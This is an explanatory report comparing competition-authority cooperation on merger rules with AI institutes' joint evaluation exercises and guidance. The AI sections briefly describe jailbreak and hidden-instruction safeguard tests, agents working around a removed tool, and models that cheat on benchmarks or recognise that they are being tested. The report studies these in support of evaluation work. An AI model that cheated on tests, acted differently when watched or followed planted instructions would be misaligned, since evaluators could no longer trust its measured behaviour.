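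Even so, most countries followed the practices only in part. The 2011 review found that about a quarter of members with merger laws met all the recommendations on nexus, thresholds, timing and review periods. In 2016 no respondent conformed to every practice in the survey, and conformity scores ranged from 34% to 95%. More than a third of the jurisdictions could not end a waiting period early, even for a harmless deal. Over 80% had no special procedure for companies in financial distress, which may collapse before an ordinary review ends. The reported jump in fast-track procedures may be overstated, because some jurisdictions may have counted a shorter form as a faster review.

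Anderson and Culliford recommended repeating the survey every three to five years. When the ICN's list of merger-procedure work was archived in April 2025, the newest conformity survey on it was still the one from 2016. Since the 2016 survey, Germany and Austria have introduced thresholds based on the price of a deal, so they could review purchases of valuable young companies with little revenue. Companies there must judge whether the target is active in the country "to a significant extent", and the two authorities needed more than thirty pages to explain the new tests. Anderson and Culliford consider this a step away from the practices. In 2017, the ICN decided it was too early to write a recommendation on such deals.

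### What caused the reforms

The ICN's 2005 study examined why countries had changed their rules. Its project group contacted agencies in 27 jurisdictions and interviewed private practitioners. Nearly two-thirds of the jurisdictions that had made changes credited the practices with helping to start or shape them. But the group had deliberately chosen countries that had carried out or proposed reforms in line with the practices, so it could learn how reform happened but not how often the practices failed to produce it. The interviewers also represented the network whose influence they were studying.

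Among the 19 jurisdictions for which the study has answers, EU merger law helped to prompt reform in eight, all European: Croatia, Estonia, France, Latvia, Macedonia, the Netherlands, Norway and Poland. The ICN's practices helped to prompt it in four others: Australia, Brazil, Israel and Mexico. The practices seem to have prompted reform mainly in countries that did not need to align their laws with the EU's. Elsewhere, they generally helped officials to choose the details of a reform or win support for it. Croatia, for example, changed its law to comply with EU rules, but its officials used the practices to persuade decision-makers. Latvia was an exception, as it did not consult the practices.

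Even this division is too simple, because the ICN had also influenced EU law. When the EU amended its merger regulation in 2004, it dropped the seven-day deadline and the requirement for a binding agreement, and the Commission cited the ICN's practice on timing. A country that then copied EU law also adopted the ICN's recommendation, whether or not its officials had read it. Norway's agency felt comfortable following the EU model because it assumed that the model conformed to the ICN's practices.

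Accounts of what prompted Poland's reform differ considerably. According to the 2005 study, EU law was a catalyst for the changes, and officials also considered the ICN's practices in the process. A Polish official later told other ICN members that the agency had dropped its market-share threshold to conform to the practices, and worried that this had been a mistake.

Other organisations and countries influenced merger rules alongside the ICN. The OECD adopted a recommendation on merger review that closely followed the ICN's recommended practices. Uzbekistan's officials said it had helped that the OECD, the Asian Development Bank and the ICN all gave them the same advice. New Zealand changed its rules mainly to keep them consistent with Australia's. Trade agreements, apart from EU membership, probably had less effect on filing rules. Many have a competition chapter, which usually requires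 a country to have a competition law and apply it fairly but seldom sets notification thresholds.

Companies also pressed for change. The Merger Streamlining Group, an association of international businesses, paid for two surveys of authorities and law firms in all ICN jurisdictions. The first, in 2003, found "very mixed levels of compliance" (Rowley and Campbell, 2005, *Implementation of the International Competition Network's Recommended Practices for Merger Review*). But in Belgium, Brazil and Portugal, bar associations or business groups opposed some of the proposed reforms. Coppola and Lagdameo suggest that some opponents may have feared losing revenue.

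Coppola and Lagdameo acknowledge that many reforms were already under way when the ICN wrote its practices, and they do not try to separate its influence from other causes. Doing so would be hard because a researcher would want to compare ICN members with similar countries that the network had not influenced, but most competition authorities have joined, and the practices have also reached countries outside it. When China was drafting its antimonopoly law, foreign agencies and bar associations urged it to follow the ICN's practices, and later drafts reflected many of their comments. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that the ICN gave reformers a common text. This text was sometimes the reason for a change, but more often it helped shape one that officials already wanted.

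In a 2010 ICN survey, 25 of 54 agencies reported barriers to adopting the practices. Legal barriers were the most common, cited by 14 of the 25. Ten said the practices were not familiar enough, and nine mentioned language. Some agencies also feared for their budgets, since fewer filings bring in less fee income.

Israel kept its market-share threshold for a different reason. Its authority could not examine deals that companies did not have to report. After studying several years of its own cases, it concluded that too many potentially harmful mergers would have escaped review without the threshold. A survey would count Israel as failing to conform, although it had examined the recommendation more thoroughly than many countries that adopted it.

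### The framework for fair procedures

The merger practices do not cover investigations of cartels or dominant companies, where an authority may accuse a company of breaking the law. In 2018 the US Department of Justice proposed a multilateral framework on procedures for all three kinds of case. American companies had complained for years that some foreign authorities gave them too little chance to answer accusations.

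The proposal became the ICN's Framework for Competition Agency Procedures (CAP). The steering group approved it in April 2019, and it took effect at the annual conference in Colombia in May. More than 60 agencies had joined by then, including some from outside the ICN, according to *International competition regulators sign new competition framework*, an announcement by Australia's competition authority, the ACCC. Paul O'Brien of the US Federal Trade Commission explains in *ICN’s Framework for Competition Agency Procedures, Part 1* (2019) that the framework's principles and administrative arrangements both borrowed from earlier ICN work, and that the new element was their combination.

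An agency that joins the CAP states that it intends in good faith to follow ten groups of principles. Among other things, it should treat foreign companies no worse than domestic ones, tell companies what it accuses them of, let them respond to the evidence, and give written reasons for a decision against them. Companies must be able to appeal to an independent body. The framework is not binding and applies only as far as national law allows. An agency whose law conflicts with a principle can register a limitation.

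Two processes are meant to turn these principles into practice. Under one, the cooperation process, an agency can ask another for a dialogue about a procedural problem, including one in a current case. The other agency must give the request "full and sympathetic consideration", but decides for itself whether to change anything. Companies cannot demand such a dialogue. The agencies keep it confidential unless they agree otherwise, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies have used the process or whether it has helped.

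For the review process, each participant fills in a template describing its procedures. The ICN publishes the templates but does not vouch for their accuracy or completeness. Participants also meet at least once every four years to discuss how the framework is working. Under the framework, they can report general trends but may not identify an agency without its consent.

By September 2021 the CAP had 73 participants, about 65 of which had completed a template, and none of these had registered a limitation (ICN, 2021). This is limited evidence of agreement, because some of the principles require very little. In the 2016 merger survey, 39% of jurisdictions said that companies could not withhold documents covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communication with lawyers. The CAP requires an agency to respect privilege only in accordance with its own country's legal norms. A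 country that gives companies little protection can therefore sign without registering a limitation or changing its rules.

The 2021 report gives examples of agencies using the framework. Costa Rica's authority considered the principles when it drafted a new by-law, and Iceland's based a website for companies on its template. A member of Japan's Fair Trade Commission said the CAP had helped strengthen protection for legal privilege there. The framework's co-chairs chose these examples to promote it, and Japan had already changed its competition law in the year the CAP took effect, so the framework probably supported that reform more than it caused it. The templates also let lawyers and officials look up dozens of countries' procedures in one place.

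Six years after the launch, the German, Polish and American co-chairs wrote that the CAP needed to be "revitalized". The ICN's *Competition Agency Procedures (CAP) Framework* sets out their plan, CAP 2.0, which runs from 2025 to 2027. They want existing participants to reaffirm their commitment and update their templates, and other agencies to join. They also plan to identify the procedural problems that trouble agencies most and publish a report on how agencies deal with them.

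The first year's programme was limited to a request for topics, a webinar and a brief report. The ICN's agenda for its May 2026 conference in Manila lists a half-hour plenary session on the project, which the ICN still described that month as under development. The plan does not add outside checks or stronger duties. The need to ask current members to reaffirm their commitment suggests that some had given the framework little attention since joining.

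### How OECD peer review differs

The OECD examines competition authorities more closely, through peer reviews. An outside expert or OECD staff study a country's competition law and how the authority applies it. Officials from other countries then question the authority's representatives about the findings. The OECD publishes the report under the country's name, with recommendations that often call for changes in the law. The OECD cannot impose these recommendations, and it reviews a country only if that country agrees.

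This method avoids two weaknesses of the ICN's approach. An examiner can notice when a country claims to require a local nexus but its threshold counts only the buyer's sales. The 2016 survey left readers to discover this from the results. The recommendations also reach the ministers and legislators who can change the statute, whereas an ICN survey goes only to the agency. The ICN's 2005 study credits OECD reviews of Brazil, Mexico and Poland with aiding reform. The OECD's examiners have also used the ICN's practices as a benchmark.

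An OECD peer review takes months of work on a single country, while the ICN collected checklist answers from 80 jurisdictions in about two months. Being named in public may also deter the authorities that most need a review from volunteering. The ICN's surveys can show where countries' rules differ, and OECD examiners can check whether a country's rules work as its authority reports.

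## How AI institutes agree on evaluation methods

The ICN's members could compare their merger rules by reading each other's laws, but AI institutes cannot reliably compare their testing methods by reading published descriptions, which can leave out small choices in the testing software that change a score by several points. Members of the AI network have therefore run tests together and looked for the causes when their results differed. They published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, agreed on eight general points in February 2026, and issued their first guidance in July 2026.

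### Why two institutes can get different scores

Most evaluations start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for grading the answers. Testers must still decide how to present each question. They may give the model only the question, add a few solved examples, or tell it to reason step by step before answering. For practical tasks, they also choose the model's tools, such as a command line or a programming language.

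The institutes then choose the sampling settings, including the temperature. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. At a temperature of zero, it picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often, so its answers vary more from one attempt to the next.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An institute that averages over attempts would report 20%, while one that uses pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, would report 89%.

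Differences also come from grading. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need a person or a second AI model, known as a judge model. People and judge models often disagree, and either may grade less reliably in some languages than in others.

Chance alone can also produce a gap between two institutes' scores. Suppose one institute scores a model at 62% and another at 70%, each using 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. For a score p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.9 points for the first institute and 4.6 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.6²), or about 6.7 points. A 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap therefore runs from about −5 to +21 points, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error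 of the difference would fall to 2.1 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

If both institutes used the same 100 questions, they could learn more by comparing the answers one by one. In the second test, the model might correctly answer eight questions it had missed in the first, and lose none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all eight would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. If the model instead gained 15 questions and lost seven, the scores would still differ by eight points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. The institutes can make this comparison only if they exchange results for individual questions as well as overall scores.

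### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in the weeks before the network first met. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Their technical staff met every week and recorded the choices each team made.

The three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer. Members thought both benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but they wanted to study the testing process. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported the scores.

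| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four solved examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason. After the correction, Singapore's score was almost the same as the American one. If the margins in the table are standard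 errors, the remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States is about twice its standard error, so there may still be a small real difference.

The SQuAD 2.0 gap arose instead because the teams had deliberately written different prompts, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs for this benchmark. The British score showed what the model did with basic instructions, and the American score showed what it could do with better ones. None of the scores was wrong, and the members concluded that reporting a range of scores across prompts described the model more fully than a single number would.

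The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and far worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had supplied the worked reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have lowered the other scores. Members with native speakers could write better examples, and the network made language the subject of its next exercise.

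### Testing in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the network summarised in February 2025. It tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test the models' safeguards against requests involving violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around those safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A judge model graded the answers, and speakers of each language at the institutes checked the grades.

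In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human graders found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. The exception was privacy, where English scored below the best other language by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The judge model disagreed with human graders in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. These disagreements were as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a study without human graders could have overestimated how well the safeguards worked in some languages. The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One response explained how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair and suggested consulting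 a lawyer. The judge model accepted it because of the warning, but the human grader did not.

People also disagreed over borderline answers, and national law sometimes changed the correct grade. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, but the same answer might have helped someone break the law elsewhere.

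The exercise had a second strand, on cybersecurity. Britain tested Mistral Large on an internal French benchmark and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that this time members agreed on all prompting strategies before they began, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

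### Testing agents

In the third exercise, in July 2025, nine members tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to complete a task. The participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States is not listed, although the testers used the American institute's version of Cybench.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, one with published weights and one without, each received 156 tasks per language in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that involved a file with hidden malicious instructions, or left out details the agent needed to complete the task safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the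 smaller one.

An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools well enough to finish certain tasks, so those figures do not mean that the agents behaved dangerously in most cases. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The Canadian team found that agents that accepted harmful requests in Farsi often managed only part of the task, while in English they completed it. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. France's team recommended separate pass rates for each type of task because an overall rate is extremely hard to interpret.

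The organisers applied several lessons from the second exercise. They used two judge models instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders, who might have copied them. The judges still disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases. During the exercise, the organisers rewrote the judges' instructions, which had at first described only ways to fail.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's team ran the same two models on the 40 challenges in Cybench and the 79 in InterCode, an easier benchmark. After a common baseline test, they changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on the results. Changing the prompt made no significant difference. Neither did removing a tool from the agent's list of available tools, partly because the software was still installed and the agents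 found another way to run it.

At higher temperatures, one model's success rate fell while the other's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues name one model as the affected one in their detailed results and the other in their summary of findings. In Singapore's strand, South Korea's team tested a different model at eleven temperatures and found no significant effect, so testers cannot assume that a setting with little effect on one model's results will have little effect on another's.

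Repeated attempts mattered more. On InterCode, where each model attempted every task ten times, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 49%. An institute that ran each task only once could therefore have reported a noticeably different result. Running more than five attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty further.

Some failures were caused by faults in the tests. The instructions for one InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, but the reported scores probably understate what the models could do. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*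 recommends checking that agents have what they need for every task, trying out settings on a few tasks first, and setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI have since run a smaller exercise of their own, following up a finding by Seah and colleagues that agents struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. In *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the two institutes used multi-step tasks like those companies might give to customer-service or office agents.

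### The eight points of February 2026

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight areas of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and say so in the report.
- They should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose settings that suit their purpose, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
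- Even with few resources, they should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's capabilities.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Reports should include estimates of uncertainty, and tests should resemble real use.
- Evaluators should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

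Under these eight points, members commit to explaining their settings but not to using the same ones. The British and American teams in the pilot could have followed all eight and still reported scores of 73.3 and 82.7 on SQuAD 2.0, but readers would have known why the scores differed.

Members and industry representatives also listed five open questions. They did not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a measured capability could lead to real harm. This is close to a question of substance, because a risk model helps determine which results should worry a government. They left open what evaluators should prioritise, which information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including the software and tools around the model.

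By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of these questions. Singapore's paper is about testing whole systems, and Canada's is about sharing information. According to AISI, France's paper recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision.

### The July 2026 guidance

The network wrote its first guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software or a judge model grades the answers, and assumes evaluators will use existing benchmarks.

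*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators first define the capability they want to measure and then choose a benchmark that measures it. When comparing models, they should always grade them in the same way. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This resolves the SQuAD 2.0 problem by making the right amount of prompting depend on the purpose of the test.

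The most specific advice concerns elicitation. If evaluators keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, the prompt may work only on those questions. The guidance therefore divides a benchmark into three parts. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust their prompts and settings on a tuning set of 70–80% of the questions, and calculate the final score on the remaining 20–30%.

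This split makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. In the 100-question example, only 20 to 30 questions would be left for the final score, and the score of a model that answered two-thirds of them correctly would have a standard error of roughly 9 to 11 points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb. Evaluators with large benchmarks can use a smaller share for tuning, but those with small ones have to choose between tuning the prompt well and measuring the score precisely.

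Evaluators should run several trials per question and report the uncertainty in their results. If a model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human ones. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether its safeguards were on. The host matters because companies sometimes run compressed versions of a model that perform worse. Evaluators should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and report any signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

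The guidance leaves out much of what AI institutes do. It does not cover:

- agents;
- tests of safeguards;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help;
- assessments that need experts in a field;
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach to testing frontier models.

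Evaluators also get no advice on building new tests or interpreting results. The network refers them to other organisations' work on agents and uplift studies. There is no section on multilingual testing, although two joint exercises dealt with it.

These gaps matter because a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would need several of the missing methods. An automated test can show that a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but the government would also need an uplift study to show how much the model would help an untrained person, and a safeguard test to show whether the model's safeguards would stop that person from getting the help. The network has sensibly standardised the easier part first, but this does not yet give governments comparable evidence about such risks.

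### The American draft behind the guidance

Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is meant to encourage voluntary use of consistent practices. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, presents findings on the reliability of agents.

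The network took its three principles for designing a test (comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs) from NIST's draft. It repeatedly refers readers to the draft for details and adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation. It cites the initial public draft, so the two texts could diverge if NIST revises that draft.

American influence was already visible in February. NIST said the consensus reflected many of its institute's ongoing efforts, and described the agreed practices as being for automated evaluations, while the British announcement of the same eight points referred to AI evaluations in general. But the guidance also draws on work from other countries. It recommends Britain's published elicitation method and testing software from Britain and Singapore.

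NIST has also begun to fill one of the gaps. In August it published a draft of AI 200-2, which describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. Comments were open until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). If the network adopts this approach too, another part of its guidance will have started from an American draft.

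### Who checks whether evaluators follow it

The ICN surveyed its members, wrote recommendations and then pressed agencies to adopt them. The AI network has completed versions of the first two steps. Its joint exercises revealed differences more reliably than a questionnaire would have, because the institutes in the pilot did not know that their software extracted answers differently until they compared results.

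The network appears to have no equivalent of the ICN's conformity surveys. Neither the guidance nor its launch announcement describes a way to check whether evaluators follow it. Checking would also be harder than in the ICN, which surveyed its own members, because the network's guidance is for outside organisations, which have not promised to follow it.

Some evidence suggests that the network's work has been useful, though most of it concerns the joint exercises. The institutes changed their methods from one exercise to the next. The EU's AI Office, which has enforcement powers, gained practice with shared methods by running tests for the third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the multilingual exercise as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English (*Emerging Practices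 for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). The citation shows that people in the industry have read the findings, but not that developers test their models differently.

EU rules may give evaluators a stronger reason to use the guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires their model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The network's guidance cites this requirement, and following the guidance would make reproducibility easier to demonstrate. But the code came out a year before the guidance, so the overlap does not show that the EU has adopted it.

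It is too early to expect much more, because the guidance was less than five months old in early December 2026. When the network looks at adoption, it could avoid a weakness of the ICN's surveys by reading evaluation reports instead of asking evaluators whether they comply. A reader can see whether a report states the number of trials, the model version and the margin of error. It is harder to verify, without the testers' logs, whether they kept their final questions separate from the tuning set.

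### Guidance and the pace of AI progress

The ICN took almost three years to write its thirteen practices on merger filings, and the task of filing a merger changed little in that time. AI institutes are writing about something that changes much faster. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

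The network published its exercise on agents in July 2025 and its guidance, which doesn't cover agents, a year later. Over that year, the time horizon would have grown about tenfold at METR's rate, or about fivefold if it doubled every five months, the slower rate Narayan gave for cyber tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not rule out.

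Evaluators will still need to report uncertainty and keep their final questions separate when models are much more capable, but the network's advice on token limits will go out of date sooner. In the third exercise, both models had almost stopped improving before they had used a million tokens, but Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The network's guidance already cites British research in which larger token budgets produced higher success rates on cyber tasks. An institute that copied the old limit could underestimate a new model, even though its partners had once tested that method together.

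Longer tasks also make every other recommendation more expensive to follow. Ten attempts at a task that takes a person 27 hours use far more computing than ten attempts at a school mathematics problem, and measuring how long people need means paying skilled testers for days. AI models can help run and grade tests, but people still have to design them. METR asked models to invent new evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

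## How competition authorities share confidential evidence

The ICN's practices on merger filings require agencies to agree on rules but not to show each other a company's documents. Agencies reviewing the same merger often want to share these documents, but the law usually forbids it unless the company consents. Companies generally consent when they are merging but not when they are suspected of taking part in a cartel. Governments have therefore made agreements that let agencies share evidence without consent, but these are few, and most exchanges of confidential company information still depend on the company's permission.

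### What agencies can discuss without consent

Suppose an American maker of dialysis machines agrees to buy a Dutch rival. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority all review the deal. Until the end of 2020, the European Commission would have reviewed a merger of this size for Britain too, but since Brexit the European and British authorities have run parallel reviews.

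All three agencies must by law protect what companies submit. In Britain, an official who unlawfully discloses such information commits a crime. Officials can still discuss a good deal, and ICN's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019) sorts the information into three kinds.

| Kind of information | What the FTC might tell Brussels and London | Company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The size of the market, the companies' published sales, decisions in earlier cases | Not needed |
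| Agency non-public | That an investigation is open, when a decision is likely, that staff think home dialysis machines form a separate market | Not needed, but the agencies must agree to keep it confidential |
| Business confidential | The buyer's emails and price data, the name of a hospital that complained | Needed, unless a law or agreement allows sharing without it |

The distinctions between these kinds of information are fine. FTC staff can describe what customers in general think of a merger, but they can't share anything that would identify a particular customer. They can say which remedy they think would solve the problem, but not whether the buyer has offered it. In countries where the law keeps the filing itself secret, officials can probably discuss timing only in general terms. The ICN advises agencies to send a link to a public document instead of a copy, to avoid later disputes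 about whether it was public.

An agency also takes a small risk when it shares its own thinking with another agency. In some countries, it may lose the right to withhold that material from people who request it under a freedom of information law. Many agencies believe they keep this right if both agencies are investigating the same case, because they have a common interest in the outcome.

In 2011, a joint US-EU working group agreed on when officials should talk about mergers under review in both Washington and Brussels. The US Department of Justice's *FAQs on the US-EU Merger Working Group's Best Practices on Cooperation* lists seven points. In the dialysis case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would contact the European Commission before closing its investigation or issuing a "second request", a demand for much more information. The agencies would speak within three weeks of the start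 of the Commission's first-phase review, and again before the Commission cleared the merger or opened an in-depth second phase. During that phase, they would talk before the Commission dropped the case or sent the companies its formal objections. The other three points are before FTC staff make a recommendation to their leadership, at the start of negotiations over remedies, and before either agency makes a final decision to seek a prohibition.

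These conversations are much less useful if one agency has nearly finished when the other begins. The working group therefore encourages companies to time their filings so that the agencies reach their main decision points at about the same time. In the United States, companies can also sign an agreement with the agency on the review's timing.

### What a waiver covers

The ICN published a model waiver for mergers in 2005. In 2013, the American agencies released their own for civil cases that also involve foreign authorities, and they revised it in 2015.

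Each company signs its own letters. In the dialysis merger, the buyer would normally write to all three agencies, allowing each to share the buyer's information with the other two. The Dutch company would do the same, making six letters in all. A hospital or competitor that has given evidence can also sign a waiver, but the merging companies cannot sign for it. The agencies do not sign. The American letter describes how the FTC or the DOJ will treat the information, but it is not an agreement with either of them.

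The FTC's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* covers documents, data, testimony, conversations and remedy proposals, as well as any internal agency analysis that contains the company's information. It applies to one investigation and to the authorities it names. The ICN form can be just as broad, but companies may choose a narrower version, such as one that only lets the agencies discuss remedies. In the United States, agency management has to approve a narrower waiver.

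Suppose the Commission has an email in which the buyer's sales director calls the Dutch company the only competitor worth worrying about. The waiver lets the Commission send the email to the FTC, which will treat it as if it had requested the email from the buyer directly. American confidentiality rules then apply, and the FTC can use the email in its own case. If a journalist requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, the FTC will claim every exemption that applies. With some exceptions, the FTC returns the documents on request or destroys them when the investigation ends. In practice, though, officials share much of the information in conversation, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions* (2015).

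Legal privilege complicates the exchange because the rules differ between jurisdictions. American law protects many communications between a company and its in-house lawyers, but EU competition law does not, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2010. The Commission may therefore hold legal advice that the FTC could not have obtained. The American agencies undertake not to seek privileged material from their counterparts, and companies can exclude it from the waivers they give the Commission. If the FTC receives some anyway and the company objects, the FTC may not use it until the privilege claim is resolved.

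### Why merging companies agree and cartel suspects refuse

Companies can refuse a waiver. The American agencies promise that a refusal will not prejudice the outcome, but warn that it may affect the timing and make inconsistent decisions more likely. A buyer with a closing date in its contract wants to avoid both, so it has a reason to grant the waiver.

Waivers can also save the companies work. They can explain the deal in one joint meeting instead of three and avoid producing the same material several times. Waivers also make remedies easier to coordinate. If the FTC wanted the buyer to sell a factory and the Commission wanted it to sell a brand made there, the agencies could discuss a single sale that satisfied both. Agencies sometimes appoint the same trustee to oversee what the companies have promised.

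For these reasons, waivers have been normal in large mergers for at least two decades. Tritell's *International Antitrust Convergence* (2005) called them typical in mergers that raised concerns in both the United States and the EU. Tritell worked for the FTC, but lawyers for companies describe much the same practice. According to Freshfields' *EU UK competition cooperation agreement*, agencies have routinely asked for waivers in parallel EU and British reviews since Brexit, and businesses have found it hard to refuse. Consent is voluntary in law but less so in practice, because the agency that asks for a waiver also decides on the merger.

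Agencies that share evidence can still disagree. US and European authorities worked closely together on General Electric's bid for Honeywell in 2001 but reached opposite decisions.

A company suspected of fixing prices has few of these reasons to cooperate. It has no deal to complete, so delay often suits it. Evidence that reaches a second agency can lead to a second fine. In the United States, executives can also go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. The American model waiver would not apply to most such cases, because it covers only civil matters and the DOJ prosecutes price-fixing as a crime.

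The main exception is leniency applicants, cartel members that confess in return for immunity or a smaller fine. They often apply in several jurisdictions at about the same time, so the agencies already know about the cartel and the company loses less by letting them discuss the case. Agencies need to coordinate raids in particular, since news of a raid in one country gives suspects elsewhere time to destroy documents. Even so, some applicants agree only to discussions about timing and procedure. In 2014 the ICN published separate model waivers for these applicants and for those willing to let agencies share evidence as well.

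### Agreements that replace consent

APEC's *International Cooperation in Competition Law Enforcement (an OECD case study)* distinguishes two kinds of national law that make deeper cooperation possible. One kind contains a "gateway" that lets the authority share confidential information without a waiver. The other lets it enter into a second-generation agreement, under which the two sides can exchange such information within set limits.

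First-generation agreements, in which agencies promise to notify each other of cases, consult, and exchange what their confidentiality laws already allow, are far more common. The United States had eight in 2005, by Tritell's count, and agreements with ten jurisdictions by 2015. It also had about 70 general treaties on mutual legal assistance, but these cover criminal cases, so they don't help with mergers.

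In 1994 Congress passed the International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act to allow second-generation agreements. Under such an agreement, an American agency can hand over evidence from its files or use its compulsory powers to collect more, even if the conduct under investigation would be lawful in the United States. In return, the foreign authority must offer comparable help and protect the evidence adequately. The Act doesn't cover what companies submit under the merger notification law, and an agency needs a court's permission to share evidence given to a grand jury.

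The United States has signed only one agreement under the Act, with Australia in 1999. DOJ's *Antitrust Cooperation Agreements*, an undated list with entries as late as November 2020, contains no other. The Act excludes merger filings, which made it irrelevant to the area where agencies cooperate most. Many foreign authorities could not offer comparable help under their own laws. Some governments also disliked the idea that American officials might use evidence those governments had gathered for a fine to imprison their citizens, or might use it outside antitrust. In 2007 a commission that Congress had set up to review the antitrust laws recommended amending the Act to clarify that agreements need not allow use outside antitrust.

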